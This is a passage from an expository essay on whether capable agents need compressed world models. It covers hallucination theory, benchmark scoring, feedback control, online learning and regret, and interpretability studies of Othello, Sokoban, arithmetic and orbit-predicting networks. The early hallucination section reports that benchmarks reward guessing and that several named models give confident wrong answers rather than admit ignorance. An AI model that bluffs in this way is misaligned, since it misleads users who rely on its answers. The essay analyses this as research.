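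The main obstacle to memorising a million birthdays, though, is the training data, which may mention Einstein's birthday thousands of times but most people's once or never.

### Why arbitrary facts lead to false answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that some hallucinations are to be expected when facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule can determine whether they are true.

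The newer paper makes this precise with a simplified model of the world. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of all the others. The training data consist of N examples, each of which gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the data, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model whose error rate satisfies

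error rate ≥ sr − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. δ is calculated from the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/W. It is the difference between how often the model gives these answers and how often they occur in the training data. Ordinary training on text should make δ small because if the model gave these answers too often, for example, lowering their probabilities would reduce its training error.

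Suppose there are 100 million examples and 20% of them are singletons. If the second term is 0.005, the third is 0.015, so the model's error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.9 and the theorem gives no useful lower bound.

The formula uses the singleton rate because of Alan Turing's idea that facts seen once can be used to estimate how many questions will be about facts never seen. If a fifth of the examples so far have appeared only once, about a fifth of future examples will probably be new. A model that has learned to give an answer as often as its training data contain one will give dates for people whose birthdays it has never seen, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The limit is close to the best possible one, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient method whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

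The theorem's assumptions are quite restrictive. It requires test questions to come up as often as they do in the training data, but users may ask more about famous people or more about obscure ones. It also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way and that facts are completely arbitrary. Real facts seldom are, since a surname, for instance, is a clue to someone's nationality. On the other hand, the theorem assumes that the training data contain no false statements, but real data contain many, which should increase the number of errors.

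A model can also escape the limit by having a large δ. One that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ equals the share of training examples that give an answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The theorem rules out a model that imitates its training data faithfully and also avoids errors about arbitrary facts.

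Models also make errors on questions they could answer by reasoning. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled out the word first and got the right answer. Reasoning can help here because counting letters follows a rule, but it could not have produced Kalai's birthday.

### When a guess earns points

After a language model has learned from text, developers train it further and could teach it to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a blind guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

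They propose telling the model that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a blind guess at a birthday loses almost 9 points on average. Unlike the limit on errors after training on text, the claim that grading keeps hallucinations alive isn't a theorem about trained models. It depends on how much developers design their training around these tests.

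Recent models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

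| Model | Developer | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, while Argon answered 48% correctly and about 2% incorrectly.

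The firm's combined score for this test was 54 for Carbon, 46 for Argon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. The two Gemini scores match the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the same formula applies to Opus, it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. It would then have known more answers than Carbon but scored lower because it guessed wrong more often.

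Part of the incentive to guess has changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and avoiding hallucinations 5%. For a model that knows half the answers and almost never guesses, another guess raises the index only if it is more likely right than wrong. The low rates of the Gemini models show that a developer can make a highly capable model that usually declines to guess, but not whether grading was the reason.

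### Keeping the facts outside the network

Arbitrary facts take far less storage than a table of answers to every question about them. A million people form about 500 billion pairs. A table recording whose birthday comes first in each pair would need 500 billion bits, but a system that stores the dates and compares them needs only 8.5 million bits and a short rule. The storage needed for the dates grows in proportion to the number of people, while the number of possible questions grows much faster.

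According to Claim 2, a bounded agent can hold a world model only if what matters is compressible. This is therefore too strong if "compressible" means that every relevant fact has to follow from something shorter. The agent can still hold a world model if the facts that no rule can shorten fit in its memory.

That memory doesn't have to be in a network's parameters. In retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents or a database and adds what it finds to the network's input. The network then only has to learn to look up a name and copy the date, which is the same short rule for every person. A database also stores a fact after one exposure, whereas the networks in the storage experiments needed hundreds of exposures to fill their capacity. If a date is wrong, someone can correct one record without retraining the network.

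Other tools let the agent avoid storing some answers. A calculator works out a sum when the agent needs it, and a thermometer gives the current temperature. But retrieval only moves the incompressible facts to another part of the agent's memory, without making them smaller.

Retrieval also takes time, and it can fail when two people have the same name or the collection doesn't contain the fact. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis also covers systems with search, because a system that finds nothing must still either guess or answer "I don't know". If the network assigns a high probability to a wrong date, the system may never search for the right one.

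## Acting well where prediction is impossible

An agent can look up a birthday in a database, but not the result of a future coin flip. Some agents do well even in environments full of such unpredictable events. If they did so without relying on any compressible structure, claim 2 would be false.

### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

Suppose a coin flip decides every minute whether the temperature in a draughty house rises or falls by 0.1°C. A day contains 1,440 flips, and the sequence is almost certainly incompressible. Without heating or cooling, the temperature would typically end the day about 3.8°C from where it started. A thermostat that controls both can keep the temperature within 0.1°C of the target by measuring the deviation every minute and cancelling it. This rule can be stated in one sentence and doesn't require predicting any of the flips.

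Ashby's law of requisite variety, which dates from the 1950s, limits what such a controller can achieve. Variety is the number of different possibilities, expressed here in bits. *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, K is the reduction due to passive buffers such as thick walls, and V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcome. With 16 possible disturbances (4 bits), four responses (2 bits) and 1 bit of buffering, the outcome must still vary between at least two values.

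Over a day of random draughts, the thermostat produces about 1,440 bits of heating and cooling, but it copies each bit from its thermometer and can then discard it. The law therefore doesn't imply that a controller needs 1,440 bits of memory to cope with such a day. Each correction comes a minute late, so the latest flip is always uncorrected and the temperature is always 0.1°C too high or too low.

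*The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds that a controller must know which response to select, as well as having enough of them. If each of 1,000 disturbances needs a different response, a random choice is right one time in 1,000. The thermostat needs only one rule, that heating raises the temperature and cooling lowers it. But if an electrician swapped the two wires, every correction would double the deviation. The disturbances can therefore be incompressible, as long as the thermostat's own actions have regular effects. Feedback also requires errors that the agent can reverse, such as letting a room get too cold, so it can't help a driver who has already steered off a cliff.

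### Looking instead of remembering

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision or a central model of their surroundings. Each robot's control system consisted of parallel activities connected directly to its sensors and motors. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes one of these robots, Allen, which had three layers. The first kept it from hitting objects, the second made it wander, and the third made it explore distant places.

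Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot doesn't have to record where the chairs are if it can look. If the cleaners rearrange the chairs at random every night, a map of them is useless by morning, but Allen's first layer works as well as before.

Kirsh (1991) agrees in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* that this approach works for many tasks. People can often finish a jigsaw puzzle by looking, because the pieces and the part already assembled show what fits where. But Kirsh argues that there is a limit to what creatures can do without concepts. A creature with concepts can recognise the same property in different things and consider new combinations. Kirsh thinks that people constantly rely on this ability, for instance when they take advice or prepare for something. A robot that buys batteries today because the shop will be closed tomorrow needs some internal information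 about tomorrow, since no sensor can show it that the shop will be closed.

Part of the disagreement is about what "representation" means. *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), a historical study that shares the title of Brooks's paper, quotes his later remark that critics often thought he was advocating no representation at all. Müller notes that the states of a robot's logic gates could count as representing the world, even though the robot has no model it could use for planning or reasoning.

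### Hedging against any sequence

An agent can also protect itself by spreading its choices over several options. The multiplicative weights algorithm does this as follows:

1. Give each of N options a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an option at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Observe the loss of every option in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and return to step 2.

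The options could be ten weather forecasters, each with a loss of 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. Over 10,000 days, the best value of η is about 0.043, so each mistake reduces a forecaster's weight by about 4%. A forecaster who has made 100 more mistakes than another has about 1/73 of the other's weight.

Regret is the difference between the algorithm's total loss and that of the best fixed option, meaning the single option that would have had the lowest total loss if the agent had chosen it every time. *Prediction Learning and Games*, a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, proves that for every possible sequence of T rounds, the expected regret is at most

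(ln N)/η + ηT/8,

which equals √((T/2) ln N) for the best choice of η. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds this is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round.

The proof bounds the sum of the weights, which starts at N. If the algorithm's expected loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds with a total expected loss of L, the sum is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). The sum is also at least the weight of the best option, which is e^(−ηL*) if that option's total loss is L*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound on L − L*. The proof doesn't depend on where the losses come from, so they can be random or chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm.

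Picking options at random is essential. Suppose an agent always follows whichever of two options has lost less so far. Option A loses ½ in the first round and B loses nothing. After that, they take turns losing 1, starting with B. The agent switches to each option just before that option loses, so it loses nearly 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, while sticking with either option would lose about 5,000.

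For large N and T, no method can guarantee a noticeably lower regret. If every option's loss is a coin flip, any method loses 5,000 on average over 10,000 rounds. The luckiest of ten options loses about 77 less on average, so every method has an average regret of about 77.

However, low regret doesn't guarantee good results, because the best fixed option may do badly. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and the only options are "always predict rain" and "always predict dry". Each is wrong on 5,000 of 10,000 days, so the guarantee only limits the algorithm to about 5,059 mistakes. Adding a third option, "predict the opposite of yesterday", reduces the limit to about 74. Lengthening the list raises the limit on regret only slowly. With two million options the limit is about 269, although the algorithm would have to update two million weights each day. The algorithm therefore does well in absolute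 terms only if at least one option on the list does well, for instance because it matches a regularity in the data.

Kasy (2024), in *Adversarial online learning*, describes the algorithm as "guaranteed to do well if anyone can do well", but asks whether this would console Bertrand Russell's chicken, which a man feeds every day until he wrings its neck. A chicken that always predicted food would be wrong only on the day it was killed, and under the theorem, that mistake adds at most 1 to its loss.

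### When the environment reacts

The usual definition of regret assumes the environment would have behaved the same way if the agent had chosen differently. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts weather prediction, where this assumption is reasonable, with the stock market, where competitors react.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show that regret can be misleading when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors every day. If it chooses the left door on the first day, it loses 1 on every later day, whichever door it then chooses. If it chooses the right door on the first day, it never loses anything. Over 10,000 days, an agent that starts with the left door loses 9,999 more than one that starts with the right door, yet it has zero regret because on each day the other door would have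 given the same loss.

Arora and colleagues therefore propose policy regret, the agent's loss minus what it would have lost by following the alternative from the start. They prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every environment that remembers all past actions. If the environment reacts only to a limited number of recent actions, an agent can repeat each choice for several rounds, so that the reaction has time to settle, and judge the choice by its average loss. With a fixed list of options, policy regret over T rounds then grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so the agent's average loss per round approaches that of the best option.

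### Playing at random

In some games, an agent can protect itself by being unpredictable. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each will on average win as often as they lose against any opponent. Even an opponent with unlimited computing power who knows the strategy can't do better, provided that they can't predict the individual moves. (A pseudorandom generator is random enough against opponents with limited computing time, if one-way functions exist.)

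But this strategy only breaks even against weak opponents too, even one who always plays rock and would lose every round to paper. If a defeat counts as a loss of 1 and a draw as ½, random play has an expected loss of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds against any opponent. Multiplicative weights has an expected loss of at most about 74 against the opponent who always plays rock, and at most about 5,074 against anyone. It would need additional options to exploit more complicated habits, such as playing rock, paper and scissors in turn.

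The minimum payoff that random play guarantees depends on the game, and in a game with unfair rules it may be a heavy loss. The player also needs to know the rules to work out the right probabilities. The rules of rock-paper-scissors are very short, so an agent can hold a compact model of the game even if its opponent's moves are incompressible.

### Planning on long-run averages

Chaotic systems follow exact rules but magnify small errors. For example, one such rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). On average, each step doubles any small error. An agent that knows the starting number to 15 decimal places will lose track of x after about 50 steps, and another 15 decimal places would only extend this to about 100. But for almost every starting number, x spends about 20% of the time below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9.

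Finzi and colleagues describe the same pattern in the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air currents. An observer with limited computation can't predict the exact state far ahead, but can learn how often the system visits each region.

Planning often requires only these frequencies. An engineer who doesn't know when the next flood will come can still build a dam high enough for a once-in-a-century flood. The dam will fail if floods become more frequent, and nobody can use the frequencies to decide whether to evacuate tomorrow. Such planning is consistent with claim 2, because the frequencies are a compact model of what matters to the plan.

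### Distant goals

These methods either respond to events after they happen or guarantee a minimum result. Long-run averages allow some planning, but only where the exact state doesn't matter. None of the methods can steer an unpredictable environment towards a specific, distant goal.

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) shows why hedging is not enough, using an environment that works like a combination lock. The agent makes a series of two-way choices, and one fixed combination has a slightly better chance of a reward than all the others. The environment scrambles its signals differently in each attempt, so they don't reveal which choices were right. With 30 choices there are about a billion combinations, and the agent can do no better than test each one separately. The right combination takes only 30 bits to state, so the difficulty, as with parity, is in finding the rule.

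An agent can have large regret without having missed anything useful. In a game from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), the agent scores only if its last move matches that of an opponent who plays at random. No agent can expect to succeed more than half the time. Over 10,000 games of 30 moves each, the opponent's first 29 moves will almost always differ from game to game, so a lookup table written afterwards could match each sequence to the right last move. Compared with this table, the agent's regret is about 5,000, although the table would be useless in the next game.

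Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, study environments that are unpredictable at only a few steps, such as a communication network with one vulnerable router. Their upper limit on regret grows exponentially with the number of unpredictable steps, but not with the total number of steps. With 10 states and 2 actions, two consecutive unpredictable steps multiply the limit by 20, and ten multiply it by 3.2 million. For the other steps, their algorithm estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state, so it learns a model of the predictable part of the environment.

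Richens and colleagues prove that agents that reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a world model. They conclude that such agents are limited to "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn how the environment works and plan with that knowledge. Randomness alone doesn't make a domain unsolvable. If every action has a 50% chance of working, that probability is an accurate model, and the theorem compares an agent only with the best possible performance.

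### Making the surroundings predictable

Agents might also do well in an unpredictable environment by changing it. *Learning and Enforcement* (Hammond, 1990) examined how an agent could impose order on its surroundings to learn more effectively. *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (Hammond and Converse, 1991) argues that the regularities an agent uses can be "created and maintained, rather than discovered". Someone who leaves their keys in one of 100 places at random has to remember about 6.6 new bits every day. If they always hang the keys on the same hook, they only have to learn one fact.

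Active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour, centres on a similar idea, that organisms act to reduce surprise. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) gives the example of an organism that acts to make its sensations match the temperature its internal model prescribes. According to *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), action can make a system more predictable by changing how it behaves.

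Some experiments support this. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) describes earlier work on agents that learned which observations were common and then tried to make their observations as probable as possible. They learned complex behaviour in various tasks without an explicit model of how the environment worked. The results probably depend on the environment, because an agent that only sought predictable observations could often get them by sitting still in a dark room.

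Hammond and Converse show that agents can benefit from stabilising their surroundings, but not that capable agents generally do so. If they do, claim 2 may be true partly because agents make their environments more compressible. Agents would still need some regularity to begin with, since hanging up the keys helps only if the keys stay on the hook. Some things are also beyond their control, such as the weather or an opponent who benefits from being unpredictable.

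## What trained networks contain and how far it generalises

Regularities in an environment, natural or imposed, help an agent only if it learns them during training. Claim 3 is that agents tend to learn them in compressed form. Researchers have tested this by looking inside trained networks, altering what they found, and giving the networks tasks they hadn't trained on.

The results support two hypotheses. Under the one-model hypothesis, a network keeps track of the situation and applies the same procedure to it whatever the input. Under the local-rules hypothesis, it combines many rules of thumb, each of which works for a limited range of inputs.

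Both hypotheses predict good performance on familiar inputs. A network with one model should also handle rare situations that its procedure covers, and should respond the same way to a situation however it arose. Its errors should have a common cause, such as losing track of its position on the map. A network with local rules should do well where many of its rules overlap and badly where few apply or where they conflict. It may also respond differently to the same situation depending on how it arose.

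### A board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, a player must place each disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and then flips the trapped discs. Anyone who has only a list of the moves so far must work out whose disc, if any, is on each square to know which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million such lists, generated by playing random legal moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was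 only 0.02%.

To look for a representation of the board inside the network, they recorded its activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares when it used activations from the seventh layer, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

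A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe's output for one square switched, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the change had not affected them. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network's output therefore depends on an internal representation of the board, even when that board is unlike any in its training.

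*Emergent World Representations* found that reading the discs' colours required a nonlinear probe. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a weighted sum of activations is enough to read this. Colour is harder to read because it also depends on whose turn it is, and combining the two is a parity problem, which no weighted sum can solve.

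### Beliefs about a hidden state

A list of moves determines an Othello board exactly, but agents often have to guess the state of their environment. Suppose a source endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and an observer starts listening at an unknown point. If the first two bits are 0 and 1, the next must be the random one. If they are 1 and 0, the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next bit therefore has a 50% chance of being 1 in both cases, but the bit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second.

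An ideal observer keeps a probability η(i) for each hidden state i and updates it after every symbol x:

new η(j) = Σᵢ η(i) · P(x, j | i) / P(x).

Here P(x, j | i) is the probability that the source produces x and moves to state j when it is in state i, and P(x) is the sum of the top line over all j. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol represent these probabilities.

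For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the correct beliefs, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't a product of the fitting method.

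Another source produced two random bits, then a third bit that was 1 if the first two differed. An observer of this source can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while differences in next-bit predictions explained only 31%. The network had therefore kept information about bits beyond the next one. These experiments read the activations without altering them, so they show that the network represents the beliefs but not that its output depends on them.

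### A plan inside an agent trained without a model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to think ahead. The agent was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with.

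Researchers could nevertheless decode a plan from the agent's activations using probes. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

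The intervention used levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. Bush and colleagues added the activation pattern for "never step here" to the squares of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added a pattern pointing along it. With these changes in its last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when they added patterns from untrained probes. A similar intervention made it push a box the long way round in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1%. Interventions on boxes in the first layer were less effective, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

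These interventions show that this agent acts on its plan, whereas extracting a model from an agent's behaviour can't show whether the agent uses it. The agent's planning procedure resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the agent also produced plans for levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. The architecture probably helped, because each square has its own group of activations and the network repeats the same computation. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another architecture and another game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

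### Many rules for one task

The Othello network also provides evidence for local rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examined how the network works out the state of the board. Under one rule, if someone has played at A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This shift is often wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

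The network also seems to use local rules to find legal moves. A move is legal if it fits one of 1,036 patterns of discs on particular squares. The researchers found 610 units that each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off one of these units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. The researchers conclude that the network probably uses a collection of independent heuristics, but they can't rule out that it has also learned a short algorithm.

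These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the network can store a single board and still use many local rules to fill it in and read it. The one-model hypothesis may therefore correctly describe the state a network represents but not how the network computes it.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, mainly a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on problems such as 226 − 68. It found local rules but nothing resembling the method people learn at school. For each operation, about 200 units in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the model's performance, and 91% of these units matched a simple pattern. One of them responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. If a second unit made answers ending in 8 more likely and a third did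 the same for answers from 130 to 160, 158 would be the only answer that all three made more likely.

To check that these units mattered, the researchers switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the type's pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer was a little weaker, so the mistakes did not come from having too few rules.

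The number format may have made this approach more likely. Llama 3 reads a number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it can't directly subtract one column at a time. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read each digit separately might work differently. They also acknowledge that they could sort the units only into patterns that people recognise.

The Manhattan networks showed similar signs of disorder. Vafa and colleagues generated routes from the network trained on random walks and reconstructed a street map from them. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the network made them. The map reconstructed from these altered routes was much closer to the real one.

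### Five samples, five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position in new systems.

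They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a new task) to output the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly, although a network that already represented these quantities should need few examples.

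The researchers also fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Five samples of its predictions gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network can predict the orbit without representing the mass, which may make this test seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was wrong too.

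However, an orbit can be described compactly without Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) finds that a transformer given a long series of past positions fits an ellipse to them and continues the curve, much as Kepler did. When the researchers restricted the transformer to the most recent positions, it computed gravitational forces instead. The orbit predictor may likewise have learned a compact model that predicts positions but is of little use for predicting forces. If so, its failure is evidence that it lacks a Newtonian model, but not that it lacks a compact one.

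### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce exactly the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search in which networks evolve without a fixed target. The researchers trained the other with SGD to reproduce the same picture.

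Each unit's response across all the points is also a picture, so we can see how a network builds up the skull. The evolved network mostly kept different features separate and reused what they had in common. In the SGD network, the researchers found what they call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that one concept is split across several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that changing one feature also changes unrelated ones. They compare it to code with slightly different versions of the same instructions pasted into many files.

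The two networks agree on every point in the picture, so no test of outputs could distinguish them. But when the researchers varied the weights, changes to the evolved network were much better at isolating one underlying feature at a time. Kumar and colleagues predict that fracture in large models would harm generalisation where training data are sparse and make further learning harder. For example, a model with separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics might learn a better method in one subject and fail to use it in the other. The skull experiment can't test the prediction about sparse data because the picture has no unseen inputs.

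### Could the local rules be one algorithm?

Researchers may find a list of local rules in a network because they are looking at it in the wrong way. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip that engineers already understood completely. The methods found patterns in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. As Furman warned, a unit-by-unit study of a network could miss its overall procedure in the same way.

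A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* explains how a short program could look like a mass of unrelated rules. A program that checks for legal moves can be a short loop, but a computer running it performs a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine did all the checks at once, they would look like separate rules. The 1,036 Othello patterns all follow from the one-sentence rule about a line of discs. Another commenter points out that working out the board one move at a time can take 60 steps, while the network has only eight layers, so separate detectors working in parallel may be close to the best it can do.

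Rare patterns could help separate the two explanations. A network that learned the general rule should have a detector for every pattern, but one that learned the patterns one by one might lack detectors for some that seldom occur. Units in three of the later layers detected 90.6% of the patterns fairly accurately. About 97 patterns had no good detector in those layers, although other layers may detect them.

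The choice of method also affected what researchers concluded about Manhattan. The map with flyovers was reconstructed from the routes a network produced, whereas Beckmann and colleagues found a faithful map inside a network of the same kind. That network lost track of its position, which differs from a random error because every later turn then starts from the wrong corner. The comparison with random errors may therefore have made the network's map look worse than it was.

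### Whether more training or scale merges the rules

Local rules might also be an early stage of learning, as memorisation was in the network that later learned modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a shift from local rules to a general algorithm in Pythia, a language model whose developers saved copies throughout its training. They found that the model gradually acquired its final set of arithmetic rules between step 23,000 and step 143,000. Those rules already accounted for most of its arithmetic performance in the early copies, and they found no sign of a general algorithm replacing them. Pythia is now an old and small model, so this doesn't show what happens in larger ones.

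Studies from 2026 have mixed results. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the skull experiment, finds that adding a pressure towards regularity during training makes a network's activations look more like those of the evolved networks, so gradient descent does not inevitably produce fracture. According to the paper, the more striking evidence of fracture comes from older or smaller language models. GPT-3, for example, could count some kinds of object much better than others. In newer models, activations for some topics form simple, regular shapes, which suggests a good representation. But the paper also notes that fracture can go unnoticed in a large model that combines so many heuristics that it seems broadly competent.

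*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) concerns planning problems in which each action is allowed only under certain conditions. Earlier work had found that language models without special training were poor at predicting which actions were possible and what effects those actions would have. After fine-tuning on carefully chosen examples, the models recovered part of the world model.

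Heuristics still explain some behaviour. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines how models compare measurements such as 900 metres and 1 kilometre. Comparing only the numbers would favour 900 metres, while comparing only the units would favour 1 kilometre. Combinations of such heuristics explain the models' answers, but according to the paper, other internal mechanisms could produce the same answers.

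The newer work weakens the case that gradient descent always produces disorganised rules, but it doesn't show that scale alone combines them into a single model. The improvements in the skull follow-up and the planning study came from changing the training, so a bigger network trained the old way might not improve in the same way.

### What predicts success on unfamiliar inputs

We can't tell which hypothesis is right from accuracy on familiar inputs alone. In an extreme example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a network has to name a column that isn't full. A network that picks columns at random is right on more than 99% of boards, because columns are rarely full.

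A better test is whether a network treats the same situation in the same way. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of partial routes through Manhattan that led to the same corner and had the same destination. A network with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. They also measured what share of the differences between distinct situations each network recognised. A perfect map scores 1 on both tests. The table compares these scores with the share of routes that were valid when random legal turns replaced some of the network's choices.

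| Training routes | Predicted next turn is legal | Same situation, same continuations | Differences recognised | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

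The consistency score correctly ranks the three networks by how well they handle detours, whereas the legality of the next turn doesn't predict which will handle them well. Differences in training data probably explain much of the gap between the networks. One was trained on random walks, which include all sorts of wrong turns, so detours are much closer to what it was trained on. It also learned from 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the network trained on shortest paths.

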